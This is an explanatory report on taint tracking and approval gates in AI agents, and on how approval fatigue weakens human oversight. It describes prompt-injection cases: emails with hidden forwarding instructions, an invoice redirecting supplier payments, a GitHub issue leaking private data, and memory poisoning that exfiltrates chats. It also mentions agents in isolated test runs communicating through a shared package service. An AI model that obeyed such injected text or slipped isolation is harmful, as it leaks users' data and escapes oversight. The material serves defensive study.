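# Taint Overpropagation and Approval Fatigue in Human-Gated AI Agents

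## What is a tainted AI agent, and when does it ask for approval?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search or an email client, in a loop. Some agents label each piece of data they take in to record whether it came from a trusted source and who may read it. They ask a person for approval before acting on data with a restrictive label. Taint is a restrictive label that new data inherits from the data used to produce it. Taint overpropagation is the spread of such labels to data and actions that the original source did not influence. It produces approval requests that protect nobody, and these add to approval fatigue, which is the decline in people's attention as requests accumulate.

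### The agent loop and prompt injection

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as follows. A program sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it returns a request, the program makes the call, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns an answer. Because the model only outputs text that the program recognises as a tool call, the program can run a security check before making the call.

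A model's context is all the text it sees when it chooses its next step. The program keeps track of where each message came from (developer, user, model or tool), but it joins all the messages into one string before every query. An email fetched by a tool therefore arrives in the same stream of text as the user's instructions, and if the email contains something phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to some address. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent also forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without knowing anything about their owners.

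Attackers already send emails of this kind. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda analysed a phishing campaign that combined an ordinary password-protected attachment aimed at the human recipient with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Barracuda also described an invoice containing hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was.

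Models now resist most such attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a newer benchmark built from attacks that had worked well across models, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time against an attacker with one attempt and 1.0% of the time against one with 15. The best model from any other developer failed 9.2% of the time after 15 attempts, and most failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Even a 1% failure rate is a concern when an attacker can send email in bulk, which is why some researchers want a check that does not depend on the model's judgement.

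### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control is one such check, in which software tracks labels through the system and inspects them before each action. The idea is much older than language models. *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that keep data from one query to the next, traces the two kinds of label to two classic security models, Bell–LaPadula for confidentiality and Biba for integrity.

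An integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label can be simple, marking data as public (L, for low confidentiality) or secret (H, for high), or it can be a list of the people who may read the data, with "everyone" meaning public. Integrity and confidentiality vary independently. In examples from Costa and colleagues, a search of a company database returns trusted, confidential data, while a search of the open web returns untrusted, public data.

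Agents constantly mix data from several sources, so the labels need a rule for mixtures. The rule starts from an order, written ⊑, that runs from less restrictive to more restrictive: T ⊑ U, and L ⊑ H. The *join* of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Mathematicians call a set of labels with such an order and a join for every pair a lattice (strictly a join-semilattice, since a full lattice also needs the opposite operation, which agents have no use for). For the two-level labels the join is simple:

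T ⊔ U = U and L ⊔ H = H

For lists of readers, the join is the overlap of the lists. If A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, then

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

and only B and C may read a text that draws on both. A shorter list is thus a more restrictive label, which takes some getting used to.

The context carries a pair of labels, one for integrity and one for confidentiality. It normally starts out as trusted and public, because the developer's instructions and the user's request count as both. The program joins each new message's label into the pair, so after n messages the context label is ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ. Whatever the model then writes, including tool calls, inherits the label of the entire context. Costa and colleagues adopt this rule because they cannot trace labels precisely through a language model. Any part of the context might have shaped the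 output, so the rule treats every part as if it had. A single untrusted email therefore makes the context untrusted, and from then on the agent and every action it proposes are tainted.

### Two policies

Labels matter only when a policy refers to them. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) call the two main policies *trusted action* and *permitted flow* in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*.

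Trusted action covers consequential actions, meaning tool calls with effects that matter outside the agent, such as sending, paying or deleting. The agent may take such an action only if the model chose it in a trusted context. If ℓ is the label on the tool call, the condition is

ℓ ⊑ (T, ⊤)

and the same must hold for each argument that needs to be trustworthy. The symbol ⊤ stands for the most restrictive label there is, so as an upper limit it lets any confidentiality label through. The condition comes down to the T.

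Permitted flow covers tools that send data out. Data may go to a set of recipients R only if every one of them may read it. If the data d has the label ℓ_d, the condition is

ℓ_d ⊑ (⊤, R)

or, in terms of lists, everybody in R must appear on the list of readers attached to d.

Permitted flow alone limits where data can end up, but it does not stop a prompt injection from steering the agent. Trusted action alone lets the agent send secret data to someone who is not on the list. The reasoning is that the user must have intended this if the context contains no untrusted text. Requiring both is safest, but the check will fail most often. Kolluri and colleagues therefore accept either for tools that send data. Data can then reach an unauthorised reader only when no attacker influenced the decision to send it, which is how Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) state the guarantee in *Flowsh*.

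Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article from June 2026, describes an attack on coding assistants in which a malicious user files an issue in a public GitHub repository asking for information from a private one. An agent with access to both repositories handles the issue and copies the private information into a public comment. Under the either-or rule, an agent that has read only the public repository can go ahead because it holds nothing secret. One that has read only the private repository can also go ahead, because nothing untrusted has reached it, but an agent that has read both fails both tests.

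The protection has a known gap. An observer who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about secret data even if the data itself never leaks. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave this gap open because closing it would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible action after any tool call that might have read a secret, which would rule out most useful tasks.

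### When a check fails

In the basic algorithm of Costa and colleagues, a failed check ends the run. Many systems instead use an *approval gate*, where the agent must stop until a person allows or denies the action. Policies in Microsoft's prototype can return allow, deny or ask.

Tools differ in what they ask the user to judge. Flowsh, built by Kim and colleagues, is a command line for agents. A command's effects are often hard to predict from its text, so Flowsh runs the command first, holds the resulting file changes in a separate layer, and asks the user about them only if they break the policy. It can't treat network traffic the same way, because nobody can take back a message once a remote server has it. Instead, it leaves the request unsent, and the agent can ask for permission to try again.

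In an example from Microsoft's article, Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One email, from a colleague named Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. To bring in both policies, we can change the example so that Marco writes from outside the company and his email counts as untrusted.

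| What enters the context | Its label | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alex's request | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| Priya's email | (T, {Alex, Priya}) | (T, {Alex, Priya}) |
| Marco's email | (U, {Alex, Marco}) | (U, {Alex}) |

The model now proposes a reply to Marco. The context is untrusted, so the trusted action check fails. Marco is not on the list {Alex}, so the permitted flow check fails too. The program holds the message back and asks Alex to allow or deny it. In Microsoft's sample policy for a workplace chat tool, such a request includes a warning that sending the message would "declassify" it and names the users who would gain access.

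If Priya had copied Marco on the original email, the final list would have been {Alex, Marco}, and under the either-or rule the reply would have gone out without an approval request. A more awkward case is a reply that reveals nothing confidential, such as one saying only that the figures are not public yet. The model wrote it in the same context, so it has the same label, (U, {Alex}). It therefore triggers the same request as a message containing every number in Priya's email, and Alex has to tell the two apart.

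### Asking about every action

A simpler alternative to label tracking is for the agent to ask before every consequential action, regardless of what it has read. Coding agents made this design familiar. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists GitHub Copilot, Gemini Code Assist, Cursor and Codex among the products that ask before writing a file or running a command. Claude Code had the same default in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic made review by a second model the default on most plans after finding that users approved nearly every request, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still documents a Manual mode that stops before most file edits, shell commands and network access.

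One advantage of asking every time is that a person can catch the model's own mistakes and its overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. Labels detect neither. An agent that misreads a request in a trusted context still passes the trusted-action check, and Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace human approval only for security purposes.

Labels were proposed partly to reduce the number of actions people have to approve. OpenAI's GPTs, which are customised chatbots, required confirmation before every tool call. In *RTBAS*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that such constant prompts would lead tired users to approve bad requests mindlessly or give up on the product, so their system asks for confirmation only when it cannot establish that a call is safe. Kim and colleagues also present information-flow control as a way to reduce approval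 requests while keeping firm guarantees.

Asking for approval only after a failed label check can reduce the number of requests. Kolluri and colleagues compared two versions of a simple agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, using OpenAI's o3-mini model. The version that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average over the tasks it completed. The version that asked only after a failed label check needed 32.4, about a third fewer, and completed as many tasks. These counts assume that a person would have approved every request. The runs had no attacker, so the remaining two thirds of the requests were made when there was no attack to catch.

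If both designs cover the same tools, the one with labels can never ask for approval more often than the one without. It skips approval only for actions that pass the check, and fewer pass as labels spread through the context. Zhong and colleagues warned of this as *label creep*, in which taint spreads unnecessarily through the agent's history, so harmless tool calls get flagged and the constant confirmations return. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case *label explosion* and concludes that it defeats the purpose of tracking labels. Kolluri and colleagues observed it on WASP, a benchmark in which agents browse simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Posts by other users count as untrusted there, and an agent with simple label tracking did about as well as one with no labels, because every tool call needed approval.

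## Why does taint spread until nearly every action needs approval?

Taint spreads because the program treats data as having influenced an action whenever it can't rule that out, and because nothing in the basic design removes labels. Both choices have sound security reasons, but together they can leave an agent unable to do much without asking for approval.

### Labels only become stricter

An agent's context label can only stay the same or become stricter as the agent reads, because a join is never less restrictive than the labels it combines. One untrusted email therefore taints the context, however many trusted documents the agent also reads.

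*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) explains why a join has to behave this way. Suppose a program may not copy a secret number *a* into a public file but may store the sum *a* + *b* there. It could then set *b* to zero, and the stored sum would equal *a*. The sum therefore needs a label at least as strict as *a*'s and, by the same argument, as *b*'s.

Denning also described earlier systems whose labels behaved much like an agent's context label. In Rotenberg's Privacy Restriction Processor, a running program carried the join of the labels on everything it had read and passed that label to whatever it wrote. The low-water-mark policy in the Biba integrity model, published in 1977, does the same for trust. A program's integrity level drops to that of the least trustworthy data it has read, and it can no longer modify anything above that level. A program could therefore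 lose write access to files it needed halfway through a job, and could regain it only by restarting.

Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) called this steady rise label creep in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of research. They concluded that label creep makes systems that assign labels at run time "too restrictive to be generally useful", because results get stricter labels than their intended use requires.

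### How quickly a context becomes tainted

A small model shows roughly how fast taint spreads. Suppose an agent alternates between reading something and taking a consequential action. Each read has a one-in-five chance of bringing in untrusted data, independent of the other reads. The agent's context starts out trusted, and the agent needs approval for every action it takes while the context is untrusted.

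The context is still trusted after n reads only if all n of them were trusted, which has a probability of 0.8ⁿ. That is 80% after one read, 33% after five and 11% after ten. Adding up these probabilities gives the average number of actions, out of N, that need no approval:

0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8ᴺ = 4 × (1 − 0.8ᴺ)

For 20 actions this comes to 3.95, so the agent asks for approval about 16 times, or 80% of the time. If only the latest read counted, it would ask four times. The other 12 requests come from labels left over from earlier reads, and they are false alarms if those reads did not influence the later actions.

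Under the formula, the agent also takes an average of at most four actions without approval, however long the task, because it eventually reads something untrusted and stays tainted. In a task with 100 actions, it asks for approval about 96 times.

Resetting the context reduces the number of approvals needed. In the table, a reset means the agent discards everything it has read and starts again from the user's request. Each figure is the average share of 20 actions that need approval.

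| Share of reads that are untrusted | No reset | Reset after every 10 actions | Reset after every 5 actions | Reset after every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 24% | 14% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 46% | 20% |
| 50% | 95% | 90% | 81% | 50% |

A reset makes the agent forget what it has learned, a loss not included in the model. If the agent carries over a summary of its work, the summary keeps the old label, so the new context is tainted from the start.

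The result also depends on the assumption that reads are independent. Untrusted data probably comes in clusters, since an agent browsing the web will read a lot of it and an agent working on internal accounts may read none. In the extreme case, where an agent reads only untrusted data in one task out of five and none in the rest, 20% of actions need approval even without resets. The model also ignores the either-or rule, which lets a message pass if its recipients are allowed to read everything in the context.

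Kolluri and colleagues found in their AgentDojo comparison that about two thirds of actions needed approval. With one untrusted read in five, the model reaches that share in a run of 11 actions. AgentDojo's tasks are shorter. Zhong and colleagues counted averages of 9 to 16 messages per task, including the instructions and the final answer, so a typical task can include only a handful of tool calls. Untrusted data must therefore appear earlier in those tasks than in the model.

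### Lists of readers can shrink even faster

In the example of Alex's inbox, two emails with different audiences cut the list of readers to Alex alone. Suppose ten people have each written to Alex privately, and an agent reads and answers their emails one at a time. The first reply passes the permitted-flow check because its recipient wrote the only email in the context. Once the agent opens the second email, the list shrinks to {Alex}, and the other nine replies fail the check, including one that only confirms a lunch date. If the agent fetches all ten emails before answering any of them, all ten replies fail. The either-or rule still allows these replies if the whole context is trusted, but after the agent reads one email from an untrusted sender, no later reply can go out on that basis.

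Integrity labels can also be lists. Costa and colleagues describe one that records everyone who might have written the data. The join is the union of the lists, so combining a text by A and B with a text by C gives {A, B, C}. The list grows as the agent works, so a policy that trusts only some of the possible authors becomes harder to satisfy.

### A language model has one context, not separate variables

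A label tracker can be more precise in an ordinary program than in an agent, because the program keeps data in separate variables and its source code shows which variables each instruction uses. Suppose a script loads Marco's email into one variable and a sales report into another, then sends the report to Priya. The instruction that sends the report doesn't use the email, so the tracker can leave the email's label out. An agent doing the same job has both texts in its context when it writes the tool call, and no instruction shows which of them it used.

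Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to read the top three emails in a mailbox and send them to someone on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent writes the Slack call after reading the emails, so the call counts as untrusted and fails the trusted-action check, even though the user's request alone determines which tool to call and who should receive the message.

Zhong and colleagues measured how often it is wrong to assume that a tool call reveals all the private data in an agent's context. They wrote 37 test cases about shopping, payments and flight booking, with private data such as card numbers and past orders in the context, and marked by hand which kinds of private data each call actually revealed. A baseline that made this assumption labeled 56.7% of the calls correctly and the rest too strictly. In about 30% of the test cases, it led to unnecessary confirmation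 requests. The researchers built these cases to study leaks, so the percentages may not carry over to everyday use, but they show that the assumption is often false even when a context holds only a few secrets.

Some excess taint arises before the model reads anything, because tools often label their results coarsely. Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the tool server that connects agents to GitHub. The server puts one label on each result and marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted, whoever wrote them. A project's own documentation therefore taints an agent just as a stranger's bug report does. For tools without labels, Microsoft suggests assuming that all of a call's arguments may flow into its result, and treating results as untrusted if the tool reaches outside systems. Labels can be as fine as individual fields in a result, but someone has to write the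 code that assigns them. Finer labels also help little if the agent combines them all into one context label, as Microsoft's experimental version of GitHub Copilot CLI does every time a result arrives.

### Decisions spread taint even when nothing is copied

Suppose Alex asks an agent to check whether a supplier has emailed about a delay and, if so, to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. The tool call that moves the meeting contains only details from Alex's request, but whoever wrote the email decided whether the meeting would move. Denning calls this an *implicit flow*, in which information passes through the choice of what to do. In an *explicit flow*, the program transfers the data itself. A tracker that looked only for copied text would treat the call as trusted, so any outsider could move Alex's meeting by reporting a delay.

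Conventional programs also have implicit flows, but a compiler can contain them. Suppose the agent's next job is to send the team its weekly report. In a program, that instruction would come after the if-statement about the delay. Sabelfeld and Myers explain that such an instruction runs whichever way the condition turned out, so reaching it reveals nothing about the condition. A compiler that analyzes the code in advance can therefore restore the label that applied before the if-statement. A tracker that only monitors the program as it runs can't safely do this, because it observes only the path taken, and restoring the label safely also requires information about what might have happened on the other paths.

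An agent has no such code for a compiler to examine. The more basic difference is that the supplier's email is still in the context when the model writes the call that sends the report, so hidden instructions in the email could change the recipients or the contents, even though the report has nothing to do with the delay. The email probably has no effect in nearly every run, but nobody can rule out an effect the way a compiler can for the program, so the strict label stays.

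### Memory and messages carry taint further

Starting a new session clears the context label only until the agent loads notes from a tainted one. Many agents keep notes, and the rules of Costa and colleagues extend to stored data. Anything a tool writes receives the label of the call that wrote it, joined with the labels of whatever the tool may have read. Suppose Alex mentions preferring meetings after ten o'clock, and the agent saves this in a session that also included an email from outside the company. The note is labeled untrusted even though the preference came from Alex. When the agent loads the note the next morning, its context becomes tainted before it has read any new email.

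In the model with one untrusted read in five, a context has about a 1% chance of still being trusted after 20 reads. Notes saved at the end of such a session are almost certain to be tainted, and if every new session loads them, the agent needs approval for all of its next 20 actions. A variant of Biba's model, in which both programs and stored data could lose integrity, had the same weakness. With careless use, every program and file would eventually sink to the lowest integrity level that any of them had touched.

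Dropping the labels when a session ends would be risky, because stored data can carry an attack into later sessions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes such an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app. Hidden instructions in a website or document got into the app's "Memories" feature, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text.

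Taint spreads through messages between agents in the same way. If an agent with a tainted context writes to another, the message carries the taint label and taints the recipient. Suppose five agents each read two items and report to a sixth, and each item has a one in five chance of being untrusted. The sixth agent's context has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of staying trusted, the same as if it had read all ten items itself. Splitting up the work lowers the chance of taint for the five agents but not for the sixth.

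### Some tasks need untrusted data

Even a perfect tracker would require approval fairly often, because an untrusted source sometimes determines what the agent should do. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks an agent to look up recipes for lamingtons, an Australian cake, and buy any special ingredients. The agent fetches a recipe from a website and orders the cocoa powder, icing sugar and desiccated coconut it lists.

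The shopping list came from the website, as the user intended, but the site could have listed an expensive item that the cake doesn't need. The order depends on untrusted data, so its taint label is correct and the approval request doesn't result from overpropagation. Zhong and colleagues want the user to make the final decision in such cases. They found many tasks like this in AgentDojo's Slack simulation, where agents often read outside websites and act on what they find.

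Overpropagation begins when taint spreads to later actions that don't depend on the untrusted data. If the user had also asked for a reminder to bake on Saturday, the reminder would need approval even though the website had no bearing on it. Counting approval requests doesn't separate the necessary ones from the unnecessary ones. If an agent asks 16 times in 20 actions, 4 of the requests may be justified, or 14, depending on how many of the actions drew on untrusted data.

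### Tracking less means missing real flows

A less cautious rule for which data counts as an influence tends to reduce *overtainting*, which is labeling data that the source didn't influence. But it also tends to cause *undertainting*, which is failing to label data that the source did influence.

Denning discusses a short program, originally from Fenton, in which a tracker misses an entire secret. The variable a is secret and either true or false, while b and c start out public:

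```
b = false
c = false
if a is false: c = true
if c is false: b = true
```

Suppose the tracker changes a variable's label only when the program assigns it a value, and returns to the earlier label after each if-statement. If a is true, the program skips the third line, and c remains false and public. The fourth line then depends only on public data, so b becomes true and keeps its public label. If a is false, the third line makes c true and secret, and the program skips the fourth line, so b remains false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to a, and its public label lets anyone read it.

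The tracker went wrong because it accounted only for the lines that ran. As one remedy, Denning proposed having the compiler find every variable that the third line might change and raise that variable's label whether or not the line runs. This again requires having code that can be examined in advance.

Splitting the program between two processes causes a similar failure. If the first process runs the third line and the second runs the fourth, b still ends up with the value of a and a public label. Denning points out that this happens even if neither process lowers its own label, because the second process starts without the first one's label. Two agents that exchange work without passing on their labels would have the same problem.

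Security researchers met this trade-off again in *dynamic taint analysis*, which follows data through a program's memory as it runs. *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) lists malware analysis and vulnerability discovery among its uses. Lookup tables are a difficult case. When someone presses a key, a program may receive a number and use it to find the matching letter in a table. Because the letter comes from the table, a tracker that follows only copied data loses the letter's connection to the keyboard, and spyware could steal the letter unnoticed. *Pointer tainting* closes this gap by tainting anything the program finds using a tainted address. But programs look things up this way all the time, so the taint can spread to data that has little to do with the keyboard.

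In 2009, Slowinska and Bos criticised pointer tainting for false alarms and missed attacks. *Tainting is not pointless* (2010) replied that many of their arguments apply to malware analysis but not to protecting programs against memory corruption. The disagreement is partly about what the labels are for, which also affects how often taint interrupts an agent. A tainted context may never cause an approval request if the agent only reads web pages and answers questions, but it could stop an email agent at every step.

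Better engineering hasn't eliminated the trade-off. Yan and Yin surveyed existing taint trackers for compiled programs and found that every one either missed flows or raised false alarms, and many raised a lot of false alarms. Those trackers worked with machine instructions, whose inputs and outputs are precisely defined. Language models have no comparably precise definitions, so systems that try to work out which parts of the context influenced an action need some other safeguard against mistakes.

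Data can also escape tracking through tools and shared storage. Zhong and colleagues imagine an agent with one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that returns sent messages labelled as public. The agent could get private data relabelled as public by sending it to its own user and reading the message back. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real case at OpenAI, where agents in supposedly isolated test runs communicated through a shared software package service. Data loses its label in such a service unless the service stores the label too.

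An unnecessary taint label leads to an approval request that the user sees and can complain about. But a missing label lets the action go ahead without a request, and an attacker who knows how the tracker works can look for such gaps. Designers who can't avoid both errors therefore have a strong reason to accept overtainting, at least as long as users keep reading the extra requests.

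## What happens when people see the same warning many times?

People tend to pay less attention to warnings that keep appearing and rarely matter. The size of the drop depends heavily on the warning's design and how often it is right. Most of the evidence comes from web browsers, phones, Windows and medical software, which all showed people warnings long before AI agents did.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 95 of 100 requests are harmless, someone who checks each one carefully approves 95, only five fewer than someone who approves them all without checking. The more useful studies also measure how long people look, what they remember, or whether their responses vary with the warning.

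### Browser warnings

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed during ordinary browsing. Each warning filled the page and advised the user to turn back, but let them click through to the site. Malware and phishing warnings relied on Google's list of dangerous sites, which contained very few mistakes. Certificate (SSL) warnings were less reliable. They appeared when the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, which can mean that an attacker is intercepting the connection but often means that the site's owner has misconfigured it.

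| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people therefore turned back at five of the six warnings. Part of the gap between the two certificate warnings comes from how often each browser showed them. Firefox remembered a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a user who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times, which produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also blocked faulty connections to some important sites outright, so its users had no chance to turn back at a warning there. This blocking could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

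Repetition may explain some of the rest. The most common certificate error in Chrome, an unknown issuer, made up 56% of these warnings, and users clicked through 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6%, and users clicked through those 57.4% of the time. Users also clicked through unknown-issuer warnings faster. This fits warning fatigue, but an expired certificate may instead be more surprising because it often appears on a site that used to work. The study didn't follow individuals over time, so it can't show whether anyone's attention declined.

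Requiring an extra click did little to deter people. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet more people bypassed Chrome's. Explanations behind a link also had little effect, since users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" text for only 1.6% of certificate warnings. Google had more success when it later changed the look of the certificate warning to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%.

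### Do people click through 90% of browser warnings?

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares coding agents' prompts to certificate warnings, and says that users click through more than 90% of those warnings without reading them. The study it cites, *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), doesn't support this claim, because it examined the alarms that staff receive in security operations centres, where they watch an organisation's network for attacks, not the warnings that browsers show to the public. It surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21.

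Older laboratory work reviewed by Akhawe and Felt does include clickthrough rates of 90% and above. In a 2009 experiment by Sunshine and colleagues with 100 participants, 90% of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through a certificate warning to reach their bank. To reach a university library, 95% clicked through in Firefox 2 and 100% in Internet Explorer 7. The newer warning in Firefox 3 lowered the rates to 55% for the bank and 60% for the library.

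The laboratory setting probably raised these numbers. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In an earlier study by Schechter and colleagues, 53% of all participants clicked through, but only 36% of those logging in with their own bank passwords did. The 90% figure comes from a few discontinued warnings in a laboratory, so the field figures of 33% and 70% are a better guide, although they are now 13 years old.

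### Prompts about things people chose to do

Windows Vista's User Account Control feature asked for approval whenever a program needed administrator rights. In *User Account Control* (2008), Microsoft vice president Fathi reported that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. Fathi worried that people were responding out of habit. In a laboratory study, only 13% of participants could say specifically why they were seeing the prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

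The approval rate is weak evidence of habit, because many ordinary programs asked for administrator rights they didn't need. The memory test is stronger evidence. Microsoft then tried new designs, and 83% of participants could explain why the prompt had appeared, a large improvement. Fathi doesn't report whether people also became better at refusing harmful programs. Microsoft also reduced the number of prompts. According to its follow-up post, *User Account Control (UAC)*, Windows 7 would by default ask only when programs tried to make changes, not when users changed Windows settings themselves.

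Early Android phones listed an app's permissions, such as access to location or text messages, on the last page before installation. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and watched 24 others install an app. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Of the 24, ten didn't know the list existed, and another ten knew about it but didn't look, including three who said they had stopped looking. About 90% of apps showed such a list, and one participant had gradually stopped worrying about location access because so many apps requested it.

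Reading the list might not have helped much. Only eight of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the laboratory participants could recall cancelling an installation because of permissions, so the list did protect some people.

Habits can also spread from one kind of dialog to another. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more a version looked like a software licence agreement, the more often people accepted it. They think that years of unavoidable licence agreements had taught people to accept any dialog that looked like one.

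Inattention leads to acceptance only if accepting is the easy option. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) describes field experiments on cookie notices with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. The design of the notice strongly affected acceptance, and fewer than 0.1% of visitors accepted every use of their data when they had to opt in to each one.

### Habituation

Psychologists call the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus *habituation*. It happens without any decision to ignore the stimulus. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues studied it with brain imaging in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015). Activity in visual processing areas fell sharply the second time a participant saw a security warning and kept falling after that. It fell less for a "polymorphic" warning, which changes its appearance each time. In 2017 the same group followed people for five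 working days and found that their attention to warnings partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week.

Studies of brain activity don't directly measure how people respond to warnings, and evidence from clinics suggests that habituation doesn't fully explain those responses. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. They received about 1.27 million reminders, for example about vaccines, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

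The study tested whether clinicians became habituated to reminders or were overloaded by them. Habituation would make them accept a new reminder less often as the months passed, while overload would make acceptance depend on how many alerts they received and how many were uninformative. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. But for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. At the median of 3.2 reminders per visit, adding one would therefore not increase the total number accepted, because 4.2 × 0.7 is only 2.9. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

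These are comparisons between clinicians rather than an experiment, so the link with repeats could partly run the other way, since a reminder that a clinician ignores may well return at the next visit. Results from other studies differ on habituation and alert volume. Ancker and colleagues cite one study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, and a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share clinicians overrode.

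### Rare targets

People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they are looking for them. This is the *prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two likely causes. When targets are rare, people need more evidence before they report one, and they give up searching sooner.

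The effect can be much larger for the rarest items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Habituation and the prevalence effect call for different remedies. Changing a warning's appearance might slow habituation, but it doesn't make the harmful case any less rare. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that many misses of rare targets were hasty responses rather than failures to see the target, and that people caught these mistakes if they had a chance to correct them.

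### Matching the response to the alarm

A third mechanism is that people learn how reliable an alarm is. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted people with alarms during a demanding task and varied the share of alarms that were real. Most participants roughly matched their response rate to that share, responding to about three quarters of alarms when three quarters were real.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are real, responding to a random 75% of them is correct 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, while responding to every alarm is correct 75% of the time. Matching also misses a quarter of the real alarms. If only one alarm in ten is real, it misses nine tenths of them.

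Ignoring an unreliable alarm can still be reasonable, because checking takes time and finds nothing when the alarm is false. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work that found false certificate warnings on a fifth of the thousand most popular encrypted sites. They accept that clicking through such warnings may be safe and rational, but point out that it can teach people to treat every certificate warning as false. People who do so will also ignore the warning when an attacker is present.

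The staff interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues also distinguished *false alarms* from *benign triggers*. A false alarm goes off when nothing relevant has happened, while a benign trigger correctly detects something that turns out to have a legitimate explanation. Most of the alerts that people called false positives were benign triggers. The agent's request to order the lamington ingredients is much like a benign trigger. Even with perfect label tracking, users could learn from such requests that the usual answer is yes.

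### What carries over to AI agents

Agents' approval requests are more like Vista's prompts and certificate warnings than like malware warnings. Malware warnings were almost always right, and most people heeded them. Most requests from an agent with a tainted context are harmless, and people learn to respond less when most warnings are false alarms. Attacks are also rare, so the prevalence effect should make people more likely to miss them.

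An agent asks about a different action each time, but this probably reduces habituation less than it might seem to, even though habituation in the strict sense concerns a repeated stimulus. Android's lists varied from app to app, and most people still didn't read them. The consent dialogs show that a familiar shape may be enough to trigger a habitual answer. Varying the content can help if people see it before they decide. Chrome put the type of certificate error in the main text of its warning, and click-through rates differed by up to 24 percentage points between errors. Firefox showed the error type only in a second dialog, after users had clicked twice to proceed, and it made little difference to what they did next.

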